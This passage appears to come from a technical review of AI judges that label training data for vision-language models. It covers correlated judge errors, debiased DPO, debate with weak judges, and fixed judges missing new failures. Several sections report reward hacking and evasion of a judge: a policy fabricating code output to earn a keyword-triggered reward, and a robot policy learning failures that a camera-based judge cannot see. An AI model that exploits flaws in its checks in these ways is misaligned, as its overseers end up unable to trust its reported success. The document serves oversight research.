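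If each of three judges rejects a claim with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, at least two of them reject it with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. In the table, majority voting therefore raises $a$ from 0.6 to 0.648 and lowers $b$ from 0.2 to 0.104. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, voting changes neither rate.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from the lower $b$. When judges miss most false claims, voting makes them miss even more. Three independent judges that each reject 25% of false claims and 4% of true ones would reject 16% and 0.5% by majority vote. For the same two answers, the share of correct labels among the kept pairs would rise from 71% to 76%, but ties would increase from 36% to 54% of all pairs.

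Real judges fall between independence and complete overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a standard formula to convert $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The earlier figure of 0.56 was for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on text-only pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, so these three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 98%. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the judges averaged 71% and their vote reached only 68%, compared with about 80% if their errors had been independent.

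Adding weaker judges to strong ones increases $n_{\text{eff}}$ but does not always make the majority vote more accurate. On RewardBench, a panel of six commercial and five open-weight judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three commercial judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

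Claim checks are questions about an image, so the most relevant evidence comes from models that answer such questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 VLMs from eight model families on VQAv2, a benchmark of short visual questions. Together, the models were equivalent to 2.9 independent voters. A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best single model.

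On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Five of the 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5-VL family and often made the same mistakes. Giving each family one vote gained 26 points on these questions but lost 1.5 points on the much larger group that both the best model and the majority had answered correctly, so the two effects nearly cancelled over the whole benchmark. Giving stronger families more weight gave a net gain of 0.5 points.

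Choosing judges from different developers only partly addresses shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between models that were individually accurate. In Bugaud's data, the average correlation was 0.67 within families and still 0.53 between them. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes examples of three separately trained VLMs confidently giving the same wrong answer while ignoring what the image showed.

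### Random and systematic errors in training

Wrong labels do not necessarily teach the policy the wrong preference. Suppose that the label is correct with probability $q$ for every pair of a certain kind, such as pairs that differ in whether they mention a rider. The expected DPO loss for such a pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $m$ is the policy's margin in favor of the truly better answer. The loss is lowest at $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is positive whenever $q$ exceeds one half. For the stronger and weaker judges in the example, the best margins are 2.35 and 0.97. The weaker judge teaches a smaller preference, but for the right answer.

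A policy can learn the right preference from imperfect labels only if the errors are spread across all kinds of pairs. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 pairs show a parked motorcycle with no rider, and one response in each of these pairs mentions a rider. If a judge mislabels a random 10% of all pairs, about 900 of the motorcycle pairs still have the right label, and the policy learns to leave the rider out. A second judge that assumes every motorcycle has a rider mislabels all 1,000 motorcycle pairs and nothing else. Both judges are 90% accurate, but the policy trained on the second judge's labels learns to invent riders.

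Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed random errors in reinforcement learning with GRPO. Their key quantity is $J$, the probability that a checker rewards a correct answer minus the probability that it rewards a wrong one. For claim checks, the corresponding difference is $(1-b)-(1-a)$, which equals $a-b$. If $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, their model predicts

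$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $s(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a positive $J$, wrong answers gradually disappear, and errors in the reward only slow this down. At $J=0$ the policy stops improving, and below zero it gets worse. The researchers confirmed the change of direction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small language model that was learning to write Python programs.

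The theory assumes that an error depends only on whether the answer is right. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. They trained language models on decimal arithmetic and built specific faults into the checker.

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips rewards at random | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final result |
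| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The two keywords had such different effects because models trained with "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound reasoning, while those trained with "python" wrote code and made up its output.

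In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the checker's initial error rate did not predict how well training went. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but training went worse. Using a correct checker for one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse took one step in two.

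Average results can also hide such faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that sometimes pass faulty code. Training did not make such code more common on average, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated on particular tasks.

For a VLM, the danger would be a judge that regularly accepts a certain kind of false claim. These text-only experiments may overstate that risk for DPO, because a policy trained on a fixed set of pairs has fewer chances to learn which false claims the judge accepts, though repeated rounds of training give it more.

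In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in visual judges. A simulated robot arm stacked cubes or put them in a tray, and a VLM decided which attempts the robot would learn from. In a control condition, the researchers shuffled the VLM's verdicts among the successful attempts and separately among the failed ones. The number of errors stayed the same, but the errors no longer depended on what the image showed.

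With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge and a camera in front of the tray, the robot left the cube behind the tray in 15.4% of its final attempts, and its overall success rate was 75.8%. With the shuffled verdicts, it left the cube there in 1.2% of attempts, and its success rate was 92.8%. But the judge's own errors were clearly more harmful than the shuffled ones in only four of eight settings, and the results in the other four were inconclusive.

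### Correcting AI labels with human ones

If a judge's errors are systematic, a smaller set of human labels can reveal them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, assume that a developer has $N$ pairs with AI labels and a smaller number, $n$, with both an AI label and a human one. Their method, debiased DPO (DDPO), estimates from the doubly labeled pairs how far the AI labels distort the loss, then subtracts the distortion:

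$$\hat{L}_{\text{DDPO}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j^{\text{AI}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left(\ell_i^{\text{AI}}-\ell_i^{\text{human}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{AI}}$ is a pair's DPO loss with the AI label, and $\ell^{\text{human}}$ is its DPO loss with the human label. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the same model wrote the answers in both sets. Otherwise, it adjusts for how likely each model was to produce those answers.

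The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they differ, it equals the policy's margin $m$ in favor of the answer that people preferred, so lowering the loss means raising that margin. In the motorcycle example, the correction would on average cancel the judge's error exactly if the human labels include a representative share of motorcycle pairs, but a rare error might not appear among them. The correction also keeps rewarding a larger margin however large it already is, so a flexible policy could overfit a small set of human labels.

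Xia and colleagues prove that the corrected policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat{w}-w\rVert\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is how often the AI and human labels disagree, $v$ is the complexity of the set of possible policies, and $\lVert\hat{w}-w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights. A better judge reduces the need for human labels. If disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, the middle term stays the same with a quarter as many human labels.

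The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy can represent the best solution, and that every relevant answer has a probability of at least $\epsilon$. For a model with billions of parameters, $v$ may be so large that the bound is useful only for showing how the error scales.

Xia and colleagues' experiments were all text-only. In most of them, they flipped 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label for 20% of the pairs. In one further test, they used Qwen3-1.7B as a weak judge and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in place of people. The win rates in the table are comparable only within a row.

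| Task and source of errors | DPO on the mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on correct labels only | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The first three rows use random flips, which are noise, so they barely test whether the method corrects bias. The last row does test this, and the correction closed less of the gap there. The model that stood in for people also graded the results, which could favor policies trained on its labels. The researchers did not train a policy on the trusted labels alone, so the experiments do not show how much the AI labels contributed.

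Their other method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, and does not need the Bradley–Terry model. DIPO consistently beat its uncorrected counterpart, but on summaries with randomly flipped labels it did slightly worse than an existing method with no correction (71.7% against 73.1%).

The same formula would work for a VLM, since the DPO loss already includes the image. But people would have to keep labeling new answers, because as the policy's answers change from round to round, old labels describe them less well and the weights $w_i$ become more extreme.

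### Weak judges of stronger policies

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found that a weak judge could be enough to train stronger policies for text-only dialogue. They trained OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model, on part of a human preference dataset and used it to label the rest. A separate reward model scored policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters about as high when they were trained on these labels as when they were trained on the original human labels, and sometimes higher. The two kinds of policy were also about equal in GPT-4's comparisons of their answers to 100 prompts.

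Larger judges brought little improvement. Labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B gave similar results, and OPT-125M sometimes beat GPT-4, which was only prompted. One reason may be that the human labels were unreliable. When OPT-125M's labels differed from them, its preferred answer was better in nearly half of the cases.

The weak judge had two advantages that a VLM judge may lack. It had learned from human preferences on the same kind of conversation, and it judged answers from a fixed dataset, so a stronger policy did not make them harder to judge.

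Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied answers from a model stronger than the judge. The model wrote a program or solved an abstract grid puzzle, then argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

For three pairs of models, debate raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, compared with hearing only the solution's author. The gain was 14.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt, for Qwen3.5-35B judging Qwen3.5-122B. Two other pairs showed no benefit.

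Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. In the notation above, $a$ rose while $b$ hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, so a developer could save computation by leaving out the later exchanges.

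Elasky and colleagues did not test photographs or train a policy on the labels. For a VLM, the same conditions would require a critic that can detect what the judge missed and a judge that can confirm it when given the location.

### Failures that a fixed judge misses

The rates $a$ and $b$ also depend on the answers. As a policy improves, it tends to stop making the errors that are easiest to correct, and an unchanged judge may detect a smaller share of the remaining errors.

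Guan and colleagues showed this effect in their main experiment with the simulated robot. The robot's task was to place a cube in a tray, and it learned only from attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successful. The judge's verdicts were not used in training. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, saw one final image from a low camera in front of the tray. The researchers looked at failures in which the gripper was still holding the cube above the tray floor.

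| Average over 20 runs | Untrained policy | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended with the cube still in the gripper | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of these failures that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

After training, there were fewer failures, so the judge let far fewer through, but it missed half of those that remained. Training had raised the share of failures in which the cube hung below the rim of the tray from 31% to 53%. In that position, the rim could hide the gap beneath the cube. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 failures with the cube below the rim and none of 160 with the cube above it.

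Only part of the change came from learning to succeed. The judge's acceptance rate for these failures rose to 41.4% even when the researchers updated the policy on all attempts, good and bad. The experiment also used only one judge, one task and one camera position, and its scripted controller used the same height settings whether or not it released the cube. A neural policy might behave differently.

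The same shift would weaken the labels in RLAIF-V, where the judge stays fixed over four rounds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge rejects 90% of obvious false claims and 30% of subtle ones. If a set of answers contains 100 of each, $a$ is 0.6 and the judge accepts 80 false claims. After training, 10 obvious and 60 subtle ones remain. The judge now accepts only 43, but $a$ has fallen to 0.39. If $b$ is still 0.2, the gap $a-b$ has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.19, and each further round produces less reliable labels. A check on first-round answers would not reveal this, so people need to examine new answers in every round.

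Making the judge stricter is a risky way to reduce its errors. In one of the robot settings where the judge chose the training data, with a much higher acceptance threshold, it rejected about two-thirds of the successful attempts in a test set, and the robot's final success rate fell from 91.4% to 72.8%. Giving the judge a second camera view of every attempt it had accepted worked better. The robot's success rate then reached 93.8% to 97.4% in all eight settings, close to the 97.0% it achieved when the simulator chose the data.
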